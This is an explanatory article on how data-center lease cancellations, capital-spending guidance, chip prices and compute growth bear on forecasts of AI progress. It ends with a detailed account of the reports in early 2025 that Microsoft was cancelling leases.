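# Data-center lease cancellations and capital-spending guidance as signs of an AI slowdown

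## The signals and why AI forecasters watch them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips, and its developers have used far more of them every year since about 2020. These chips provide computing power, or compute, which engineers measure either in operations per second or as the total operations used to train or run a model. Compute is expensive, so people who forecast AI watch budgets as well as research papers. Their forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, such as doing most of the work that people do, are called AI timelines.

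Four kinds of news have made forecasters ask whether AI spending was about to fall: a large company canceling leases on data centers (the buildings that house the chips), a cloud company changing its published spending plans, a smaller cloud company struggling with its debts, and a sudden drop in technology shares. Shares dropped this way in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that it said rivaled American ones at a fraction of the cost.

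News of lease cancellations is hard to interpret. In February 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) reported that, according to analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen, Microsoft had cancelled leases on "a couple of hundred megawatts" of American data-center capacity, which the industry measures by electric power draw. One of the biggest buyers of AI compute seemed to have bought too much. Yet in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together invested over $210 billion in long-lived assets, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The cancellations may have had little to do with demand, demand may have dipped briefly, or a few hundred megawatts may have been too little to matter against the total. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of who buys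 what from whom.

### Who pays whom

The AI industry gets its money from people and businesses that pay to use AI, and from investors and lenders who expect many more customers later. Much of this money passes through the AI labs, the companies and divisions that develop the most capable models. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are part of larger firms. OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known independent labs, own very little hardware. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the firms that rent hardware to such labs.

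Most of those suppliers are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies. Here the term mainly means Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, though some counts add Oracle. Including Oracle, these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

CoreWeave belongs to a different group, the neoclouds. These younger companies, which include Nebius and Nscale, mainly rent out AI chips and often borrow heavily to buy them. CoreWeave's revenue grew from $16 million in 2022 to $1.92 billion in 2024, and 62% of the 2024 figure came from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025), which cited the company's filing for its stock-market listing. A hyperscaler can therefore be both a neocloud's rival and its main customer, and a change in the hyperscaler's plans can leave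 the neocloud struggling to repay its debt. CoreWeave has kept growing, and its *2025 Annual Report* lists annual revenue of $5 billion and more than 850 megawatts of active power across 43 data centers.

Hyperscalers and neoclouds also pay landlords and chip makers, above all Nvidia. The landlords build data centers and lease them out, often to a single tenant. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) attributes $60.1 billion of that to hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion to AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. A forecaster who watches only the hyperscalers' budgets therefore misses about 44% of Nvidia's data-center sales.

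The contracts along this chain differ considerably in how firmly they bind, which affects where trouble would show first. The clearest view so far comes from the prospectus Anthropic published for its own listing in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that about 80% of the company's $16.28 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud compute, and it must pay much of that regardless of its sales. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives minimums of $44.9 billion for Microsoft, $110 billion for Amazon and $121.3 billion for Google.

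If AI customers lost interest, the labs' revenue would fall within weeks, but the cloud companies would still hold contracts that run into the 2030s. The cloud companies' spending plans could therefore look healthy for some time after demand fell. These contracts protect them only if the labs can pay, and Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that a right to payment does not guarantee that Anthropic will have the money. Some contracts can also end early. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of the rocket company SpaceX, but after the first months of 2027 either side can end those agreements on 90 days' notice.

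Some AI suppliers also invest in their customers. In 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Amazon bought about $5 billion, and both sell compute to Anthropic. Nvidia invests in CoreWeave, buys from it and sells to it. A sale to such a customer is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to an unrelated company, because the seller has helped to pay for the purchase.

### Capital spending, guidance and leases

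Capital spending, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets it will use for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Some of these assets last longer than others. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking gear, which the company expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centers, which it expects to use for seven to 40 years. A company that turns cautious can stop ordering servers fairly quickly, but it would find it harder to stop building a half-finished campus.

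Guidance is a company's public statement of what it expects to spend or earn in a future period. Companies usually give it with their quarterly results, often as a range, and may revise it later. In January 2026, for example, Meta expected to spend $115–135 billion that year, and by October it had changed the range to $135–145 billion. Guidance is useful because it comes from the company itself, but it lacks detail. Amazon's 2026 figure of about $220 billion covers the whole business, and the company says only that "the majority" is for its cloud division.

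A data-center lease is a contract to rent all or part of a building, usually for many years. Before signing one, the tenant often signs a statement of qualification, which does not yet commit it to rent. Companies seldom announce that they have dropped either one, so news of cancellations comes from channel checks, in which an analyst asks suppliers, landlords and brokers what a company is doing. This news can come well before any change in spending guidance, but it is secondhand and usually doesn't include the reason for the cancellation.

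Share prices react faster than any of these signals but are harder to interpret. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, describes how Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day in October 2026, although Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled. Much of the worry was about slower growth in Google's search business.

### From spending to timelines

Why should any of this matter to somebody who wants to know when advanced AI will arrive? The argument has three steps:

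1. AI progress needs growing compute.
2. Growing compute needs growing spending.
3. So a fall in spending delays advanced AI.

The most explicit case for the link between compute and progress comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by "time horizon": the length of software task, in hours of a human professional's work, that an AI system completes half the time. In their model a system's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and the algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute as well. Compute thus enters twice. If both it and the time horizon have grown at steady rates, as they roughly did from 2019 to 2025, it follows that

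growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute,

where *c* is a constant. Halve the growth of compute and the growth of the time horizon halves too. Applied to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model puts systems that can do one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If the systems must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

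That would make spending very important. But the result rests on a stated assumption that compute, not researchers' work, limits how fast algorithms improve. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improving AI software cause runaway progress without more chips. People still disagree about whether it can be ruled out. In July 2026 Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode on AI forecasts, considered a lab that replaces all its staff with AIs. The pace of research might only double if it still had to wait for compute, or it might rise tenfold or twentyfold; he did not claim to know which.

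There is also some evidence that AI progress is not strictly proportional to compute. Wiblin puts the doubling time of the time horizon at seven months up to mid-2024 and four months since, which is a 75% faster rate of growth. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so its growth rate did not rise by nearly that much. Something besides the quantity of chips seems to have helped. The DeepSeek episode also raised the possibility that good models need much less compute than people had supposed.

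The link between spending and compute is firmer, but people often overstate it. Compute accumulates, so the stock can grow even when spending doesn't. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, while hyperscaler capex grew by some 70%. So roughly 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. If spending had then stayed flat and chips had become about 30% more cost-effective, as they have each year in the past, the next year would have added around 17 million more, and the stock would have grown by nearly 90%. Keeping compute growing at its recent pace, however, does require spending to grow.

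Compute growth can also slow without any cuts, because bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting. It argues that investors will not commit to a thousandfold increase at once, but will fund one stage and look at the returns before deciding on the next. If that is right, changes in guidance are worth watching because they are one of the few ways outsiders can see those decisions. By October 2026, the slowdown Epoch AI expected had not appeared in the hyperscalers' spending, but signs of financial strain had. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, put the four companies' expected capex for 2026 at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level two years earlier. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash from its operations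 minus its capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year.

The inference from lower spending to later AI assumes that frontier labs would be the ones to get less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute, all at the frontier, probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, social media recommendation systems, and many other uses. A lab with fast-growing revenue can outbid these users, so frontier compute could keep growing quickly for a while even if growth in the total slowed. But the labs have limited room to expand this way. If OpenAI and Anthropic held 20% of the world's compute and their share grew by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and pass 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the total, and a cut in total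 spending would affect them almost directly.

### Four causes behind one headline

This reasoning assumes that a given piece of news points to less spending on AI. But a cancelled lease or a lower forecast can have at least four causes, which support different conclusions.

| Cause | Total compute | AI timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Demand pullback: the buyer expects less use of, or less return from, AI compute | Lower | Longer |
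| Supply constraint: the buyer still wants the project but lacks power, permits, chips or a building | Lower for a time | Somewhat longer |
| Reallocation: spending or capacity moves between sites, owners or companies | About the same | About the same |
| Efficiency gain: the same AI work needs fewer chips | Lower or higher | The same or shorter |

A demand pullback should change a forecast most. There will be less compute, and a well-informed buyer has concluded that AI is worth less than it had thought, which is evidence about the technology itself. TD Cowen's analysts first leaned towards this reading of the Microsoft cancellations, but stressed that it was only their interpretation.

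Within days their explanation had changed to reallocation. They said OpenAI was moving its business to other suppliers such as Oracle, and that the effect on demand for leased data centers was "net neutral". Large amounts of capacity can change hands without changing the total. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s that xAI (now SpaceXAI) had built for its own models. Such deals could even bring advanced AI slightly closer if the chips go to a lab that uses them better.

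A fall in spending is most likely to mislead when AI is becoming more efficient. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, ability depends on compute times algorithmic efficiency, so if efficiency triples while compute falls by a third, the product still doubles. Having fewer chips does hurt later progress, because it means fewer experiments. Spending also may not fall at all, because cheaper AI may attract enough new use to absorb the savings. Meta told investors in October 2026 that it expected to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. In the same quarter, it raised the bottom of its spending range by $5 billion.

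A power shortage can slow the growth of compute even when demand is strong. How much it should lengthen a timeline depends on how long the shortage lasts and whether the chips can be used elsewhere in the meantime. In a mild case, Microsoft lowered its expected spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion in October 2026 because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," said its finance chief, Amy Hood. Executives would rather report a shortage of buildings than a shortage of customers, so it helps to have an independent check. The rental price of chips is a reasonable one, because it should fall when buyers lose interest and rise when they cannot get enough. Wiblin reported that by July 2026 the price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since the previous December.

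## How spending becomes computing power and AI progress

If a large cloud company cut its AI budget today, the next few AI models would probably still come out on schedule. The chips for training them are already running or on order, and the data centers for the models after those are under construction. The cut would affect later models, after a delay that depends on what the company stopped buying.

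### From a budget to a new model

Renting is the quickest way to turn money into compute. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a company could rent up to a few thousand chips with almost no wait. A company that wants tens of thousands usually has to buy them, which takes about half a year.

The chips also need a building and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary AI data center takes one to two years to build, and that a very large one, or a big power plant to supply it, takes two to three. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracks through satellite images and permits, the time from the start of construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, at around two years and $32 billion.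 xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion will probably take four or five years. Companies order chips while the building goes up, so the wait for chips overlaps with construction.

Once a data center's roof is finished, Epoch AI assumes it takes another 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Some companies have become much faster at putting delivered hardware into service. CoreWeave needed about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it had cut the time from loading dock to live service by nearly half in its largest regions. Even so, many of the chips sold are not yet running at any given moment. Epoch AI thinks that between 12 and 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers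 had sold by the end of 2025 were in operation.

Then the lab has to train and test a model. The table below assumes six months for that.

| What gets cut | Compute falls short after | New models feel it after |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Days or weeks | Up to 6 months |
| Chip orders | 6 months to 1 year | 1 to 1.5 years |
| New data centers | 1 to 3.6 years | 1.5 to 4 years |
| New chip factories | 4 to 5 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |

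Existing contracts can push these dates back further. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, put Google's commitments alone at $811 billion. The total of nearly $2 trillion is more than two and a half times what the four hyperscalers expected to spend in 2026, although it also includes Apple's commitments. Labs can also hide a shortage for a while by moving chips from other work into training. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even if labs' total compute grew more slowly.

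Because of this delay, forecasters cannot quickly use new models to confirm or refute news of a cut. A lease that Microsoft dropped in February 2025 on a building not yet started would have affected models in the second half of 2026 at the earliest, so the steady stream of releases before then is not evidence that the cancellations were harmless. The delay also gives a company time to reverse a cut, and one that lasts only a few months may have little visible effect.

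### What a dollar buys

How much compute a budget produces depends on three things:

compute added = spending × share spent on AI chips ÷ price per unit of compute

The usual unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent. If the makers' specifications show that a chip can do twice as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, it counts as two.

It is hard for outsiders to tell what share of capital spending goes to AI chips. Microsoft's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was $41 billion. About two thirds of it went to short-lived assets, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip, and ordinary processors (CPUs). The rest went to longer-lived assets, such as data-center sites. AI chips therefore made up less than two thirds of the total, but Microsoft doesn't say how much less.

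The price of a unit of compute usually falls because each generation of chips delivers more performance per dollar. Over the long run, performance per dollar has improved by about 30% a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has improved by around 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. The gains come in spurts, with an improvement of only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

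These spurts can make spending a poor guide to compute. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up as follows:

| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in compute sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

Anyone who watched only the dollars would have seen growth fall from about 210% to 63% and might have concluded that the boom was fading. The growth of compute hardly slowed. (Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents, which measures performance a little differently, gives growth of 2.7× for 2025.)

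Conversely, spending can grow faster than the compute it buys when components become more expensive. A company might spend $100 billion one year and $150 billion the next, with 60% going to AI servers both times. In the first year, one H100-equivalent costs $30,000, so $60 billion buys 2 million of them. In the second year, higher memory prices raise the cost of each unit to $36,000, so $90 billion buys 2.5 million. The company's spending rises by 50%, but the compute it buys rises by only 25%.

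If the unit price rose by 45% instead, the company would get 2.07 million units, and nearly all of the extra $30 billion would go to higher prices. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reported that manufacturers had raised prices by as much as 45% months after customers signed contracts, and that financial firms paid anyway because they valued the compute so highly.

Better chips help offset the surcharge. If the second year's chips did 49% more work per dollar before counting the 45% surcharge, the company would get 3.1 million units with the surcharge, compared with 4.5 million without it. An outsider who saw only the company's total spending could not tell these cases apart.

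### Slower growth at record spending

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the compute chip makers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests that any slowing may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently started shipping its next chips, Rubin, but had booked no sales of them by the end of July.

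Growth of 2.5-fold is still very fast, but sustaining it would require spending on chips to rise by about 68% a year if chips keep getting 49% more cost-effective each year. If spending rose by only 30%, it would still reach a record level, but growth in the compute added would fall to 1.9-fold. If spending kept rising by 70% but chips improved by only 6%, as they did before mid-2024, growth would fall to 1.8-fold.

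Shortages have a similar effect, because extra spending mostly raises prices when suppliers can't deliver many more parts. Memory is the clearest case. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint for DRAM, the main kind of computer memory. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%, which implies that the average price rose about 4.5-fold.

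The computing power used to train a single model can also grow more slowly without a change in budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the training compute of frontier models has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, and about a third of that growth came from running chips for longer. Training runs of much more than a year look unlikely, partly because a lab may do better to start later with newer methods. Once runs stop getting longer, growth drops to about threefold a year unless labs add chips faster.

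Capacity for running AI depends on more than operations per second. Capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to a November estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The difference comes largely from memory. An AI model first processes its input, which mostly takes arithmetic, and then writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. For every token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters and its stored record of the text so far, so they can easily spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

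Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, as an example. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips has to read about 500 gigabytes of parameters at each step of generating text, whether it is serving one user or several hundred. It also has to read the record of earlier text, which gets large when the model runs as an agent. By this estimate, all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second in reply to short requests, but only 500 million if each request came with 128,000 tokens of context. Counting only the operations chips can perform therefore understates how much faster memory and better links between chips help agents.

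When interpreting the slowdown in compute growth, a forecaster who cares about how much work AI agents can do in the economy should put more weight on the 4.6-fold figure. The 2.5-fold figure is probably the better guide for training new models, where arithmetic matters more. Memory supply has also been tight. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit, were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025.

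### Better algorithms may need more chips

AI also improves because researchers find ways to do more with the same compute. Forecasters call the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute".

Whitfill and colleagues estimate from the growth of time horizons that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly twofold to 37-fold. At the 3.5-fold rate, and with training compute growing 4.8-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 17-fold a year. Algorithms would account for a little under half of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

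A spending cut slows the algorithms too, because researchers need compute for their experiments. The final training of a model may use only a small part of a lab's research compute: in one of their calculations, Whitfill and colleagues assume a tenth. They describe the link to algorithms with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

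Because *A* is in the denominator, progress slows unless *E* keeps rising. When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. An earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95, so in the long run doubling experimental compute would nearly double algorithmic efficiency.

In this model, doubling training compute while the algorithms stay the same lengthens the time horizon by about 37%. Doubling experimental compute as well, and waiting for the better algorithms that follow, lengthens it by about 85%. About half of the slowdown from a spending cut therefore comes from discoveries that researchers don't make. This part is also the hardest to see from outside, because labs don't announce which experiments they couldn't run.

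### What slower growth does to timelines

In this model, if the growth rate of compute halves for two years and then recovers, the time horizon reaches every later milestone about a year late. If the growth rate halves permanently, the remaining wait for each milestone doubles, so one that was three years away is now six years away. The first headlines about a short pause in spending and a lasting slowdown may look the same, even though their effects are very different.

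The rule also explains why the delays that Whitfill and colleagues forecast are longer for harder milestones. In OpenAI's projections, compute growth slows only from about 2028, so AI systems would reach the easier milestones before the slowdown had much effect. The forecast delay for one-month tasks is four years if the systems must succeed half the time, and seven years if they must succeed 80% of the time.

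The reliability of these numbers depends mainly on whether compute keeps lengthening time horizons as it has so far. The researchers tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. Correcting for how developers had trained the larger models removed part of the flattening. If the rest is real, each further gain takes more compute than the last, and a slowdown would delay systems that can do one-week tasks by seven years instead of two. The researchers note that two model families are limited evidence.

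Epoch AI's work on lead times reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. In mid-2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. Epoch AI expected the date to slip to around 2035 because bigger projects take longer to complete. It said the delay might be shorter because companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and better tests of AI's economic value might let investors commit without waiting for a finished product.

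The labs have not slowed down so far. By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in that quarter. This doesn't refute the forecast, because both companies started from sums that investors could still afford to multiply, and growing at the same rates from here would take far more money.

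Chip supply and training data could also become limits, even with unlimited funds. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents might be available for training by 2030, enough for a training run 5,000 to 300,000 times larger than GPT-4's. The indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text, and images, video and audio might triple the usable data. The range for chips is too wide to show whether money or chips will run short first, but the study suggests there was room for several more years of growth.

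Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expected shorter delays than Whitfill and colleagues did. They thought limits on compute would slow the trend only "somewhat", because companies would respond by investing more in algorithms. They also expected AI systems to take over a substantial part of AI research once the systems' time horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to one-month tasks.

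### Whether AI researchers could make up for missing chips

If AI systems do the work of researchers, a lab can have far more research labor than it could ever hire, and could perhaps keep improving its algorithms quickly with the chips it already has. Whitfill and colleagues' main model excludes this possibility by assuming that only compute drives algorithmic progress, but an appendix adds research labor as a second input. Using the earlier estimates for OpenAI, doubling research labor eventually improves algorithms by about 55%, while doubling experimental compute improves them by about 24%. The forecast barely changes, however, because OpenAI's staff grows only about 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of 50%.

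AI labor could grow much faster than that. If all compute were frozen, the same figures imply that research labor would have to grow about 60-fold a year, doubling every two months, to keep the time horizon doubling every seven months. No human workforce could grow that fast, but AI systems might for a time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. This figure measures how much the researchers use the agents, which may be very different from how much research the agents get done.

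AI researchers run on chips, as experiments do, so a lab with fixed compute has to divide its chips between the two. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then find better algorithms and raise efficiency again. With the OpenAI figures, this feedback loop gradually slows. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but they eventually raise efficiency by only another 55%, and each further round adds less. For the loop to speed up, each doubling of efficiency would have to raise effective research labor about threefold, which could happen if the AI researchers became more capable as well as more numerous.

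In the equation behind these figures, labor can always substitute for compute, though less and less effectively. Skeptics doubt this because they think an idea isn't worth much until it has been tested at a realistic scale, so a million brilliant researchers would mostly be waiting for the same chips. Some experiments also have to be run one after another, and extra researchers can't shorten the sequence much. But better researchers could design smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from each. In sciences with expensive equipment, further research effort has generally remained useful. Existing data can't settle the question, because labs have added researchers and chips at the same time, and no lab has yet tried to make progress with far more labor and no more compute.

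If a company stops building data centers today, the cut will affect new models in one and a half to four years. If AI systems take over most AI research before then, and need as little extra compute as optimists believe, the effect would come too late to delay advanced AI by much. If compute remains the bottleneck, the same cut could delay advanced AI by years.

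## How data-center leases are cancelled, and the Microsoft reports of 2025

When a company gives up a data center, the amount of compute the world loses depends on how far the deal had got and who takes the space. Dropping a proposed site costs a tenant almost nothing, and another company can often step in, but leaving a finished building can cost years of rent. The Microsoft "cancelled leases" in the headlines of early 2025 were deals at several stages, many of which had never reached a signed lease.

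### The life of a lease

A large tenant begins by telling landlords how much power it wants, where, and by when. If a site looks suitable, the two sides may sign a letter of intent, which sets out the main terms but normally leaves both free to withdraw. The next step is a firmer document called a statement of qualification, which Redmond Magazine's *Analysts Warn of AI Cooling* (2025) describes as a signed intent to lease. Gizmodo's *Analysts Notice Microsoft Quietly Cancelling Data Center Leases* reports that TD Cowen's analysts thought almost 100% of these statements become leases, so they found it odd when Microsoft stopped converting some of its own.

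A tenant that signs a lease usually owes rent from the day the landlord hands over the building. The landlord can borrow against the promised rent to fund construction. The tenant buys the chips itself and installs them near the end of construction.

When a data center is still under construction, the landlord and tenant agree on a date when it should be ready for service. If power or equipment arrives too late, the tenant may have the right to cancel at little cost. Otherwise, it has to pay to leave or find another company to take over the lease.

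| Stage | How the tenant can leave | Usual cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Site search | Stop talking | Staff time |
| Letter of intent | Let it expire | Little, perhaps a deposit |
| Statement of qualification | Decline to sign the lease | Little money, some goodwill |
| Signed lease, building under construction | Cancel if the landlord is late, or negotiate | Little if the landlord is late, otherwise possibly a large payment |
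| After handover | Sublet the space, or pay and leave it empty | Up to the rest of the rent |

A dropped lease may also take years to show up in a company's accounts. Microsoft counts many of its largest leases as capital spending, but the timing depends on when the landlord delivers the site. Microsoft (2025) told investors in October that such leases made up $11.1 billion of its $34.9 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2025. If the company had dropped the lease on a building due in 2027, its reported spending for 2025 would have been the same.

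### Why large tenants reserve more than they use

Landlords often fail to deliver on time, so a tenant that needs one site may pursue several. Bisnow's *Amazon The Latest Tech Giant To Pause Data Center Leasing* quotes an April 2025 post by Kevin Miller, who runs Amazon's data centers. Miller wrote that the company considers "multiple solutions in parallel" and, once one is clearly the best, withdraws from the others. He explained that some options turn out to cost too much or arrive too late.

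Suppose a company needs 100 megawatts by a certain date, and each 100-megawatt site it considers has a 60% chance of being ready in time. Pursuing three sites instead of one raises its chance of getting the capacity from 60% to about 94%, if the sites' chances are independent. But it will use at most one of them, so on average it gives up about two sites, or 200 megawatts. An analyst who added up the capacity landlords lost would see a large retreat, even though the company's needs had not changed.

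A tenant may also reserve space to keep it from rivals. *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Microsoft did this on a huge scale. It estimates that Microsoft signed more than 60% of all new leases for ready-to-use data centers from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, and tied up much of the remaining market with non-binding letters of intent. Microsoft later let those letters expire, but it might never have used some of the capacity it gave up.

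Large tenants also lease in bursts. Analysts at the bank Wells Fargo told clients that tenants usually follow a period of heavy leasing with 6 to 12 months of "digestion" before leasing more. They cited Google, which dropped close to 2 gigawatts of signed leases in 2024 and then sharply accelerated its leasing in 2025. If that figure is right, Google dropped about ten times as much leased capacity as Microsoft did in the widely reported case.

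### What a channel check can find

Channel checks work because a tenant can't leave a deal without other people noticing. The landlord needs a new tenant, brokers hear that space is available, and equipment makers see customers postpone orders.

A landlord may not know why a tenant left, or may have been given an excuse. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft cancels 200MW of AI data center leases* reported that in February 2025, TD Cowen's analysts couldn't tell whether Microsoft was delaying its pending leases or ending them for good. Landlords also can't easily see what a tenant is building on its own land, and they may not learn for weeks or months who will take the empty space. Channel checks therefore tend to pick up exits before replacements.

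SemiAnalysis tracks individual buildings, which takes more work but also covers the tenant's own construction. On 17 December 2024, two months before the headlines, its analysts told clients that Microsoft had left several leases. When a claim spread in 2026 that half of that year's planned American capacity would be late or cancelled, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) again recommended going through the filings one by one.

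### The Microsoft reports, February to April 2025

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI was already changing when the first report appeared. In late December 2024, Microsoft revealed it was pausing later phases of a large project in Wisconsin, which TD Cowen's contacts said was for OpenAI. On 21 January, the two companies ended an arrangement that required OpenAI to get all its compute from Microsoft. The same day, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank pledged to spend $500 billion on Stargate, a program of data centers for OpenAI.

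Besides the 200 megawatts of cancelled leases, which involved at least two private operators, TD Cowen's analysts reported other changes at Microsoft in their note of 21 February. Microsoft was turning fewer statements of qualification into leases and had moved a considerable part of its foreign spending to the United States. They also reported that it had abandoned several deals of more than 100 megawatts each during negotiations and let letters of intent for over a gigawatt expire. Microsoft had also given up at least five parcels of land that it had under contract, according to Bisnow's *Microsoft Scraps Data Center Leases Amid Possible Oversupply*. The analysts considered the land especially significant because companies buy land for growth that is still years away.

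Investors treated this as news about the whole industry. When markets opened on Monday, shares in Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy fell, though neither company depends mainly on Microsoft. Microsoft replied that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas, but still planned to spend over $80 billion in the financial year ending in June. The report and the reply could both be true, because only about four months of the financial year remained and most of the abandoned deals were for buildings that would have opened long after it ended.

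TD Cowen's second explanation, that OpenAI was moving work to Oracle, came out that same Monday. In a further note, summarized in TipRanks' *TD Cowen says Microsoft cancellation of data center leases*, the analysts tied the cancellations specifically to late delivery of power and equipment. In the first note, they had treated such delays as a pretext and compared them with the reasons Meta gave for leaving leases in 2022. They now reported that Microsoft was looking for more space in places where it already had data centers, and that demand for large leased data centers was higher than a year earlier. Oracle, Google and Meta wanted more, and Amazon's demand was steady.

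On 26 March TD Cowen's analysts reported a much larger figure, that Microsoft had abandoned projects totaling 2 gigawatts in the United States and Europe over six months, according to Babu and Lamba (2025), in *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*. The analysts blamed an oversupply "relative to its current demand forecast", which came mostly from Microsoft's decision not to support more training by OpenAI. They also found that Google was taking over some of the capacity abroad, and Meta some of it in the United States. Microsoft repeated that its $80 billion plan was on track.

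In April, Microsoft itself confirmed that it was "slowing or pausing" some early-stage projects. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center* that these included three sites in Licking County, Ohio, two of which Microsoft would keep as farmland. Microsoft owned the sites, so this was a slowdown in its own construction, which checks with landlords could easily have missed.

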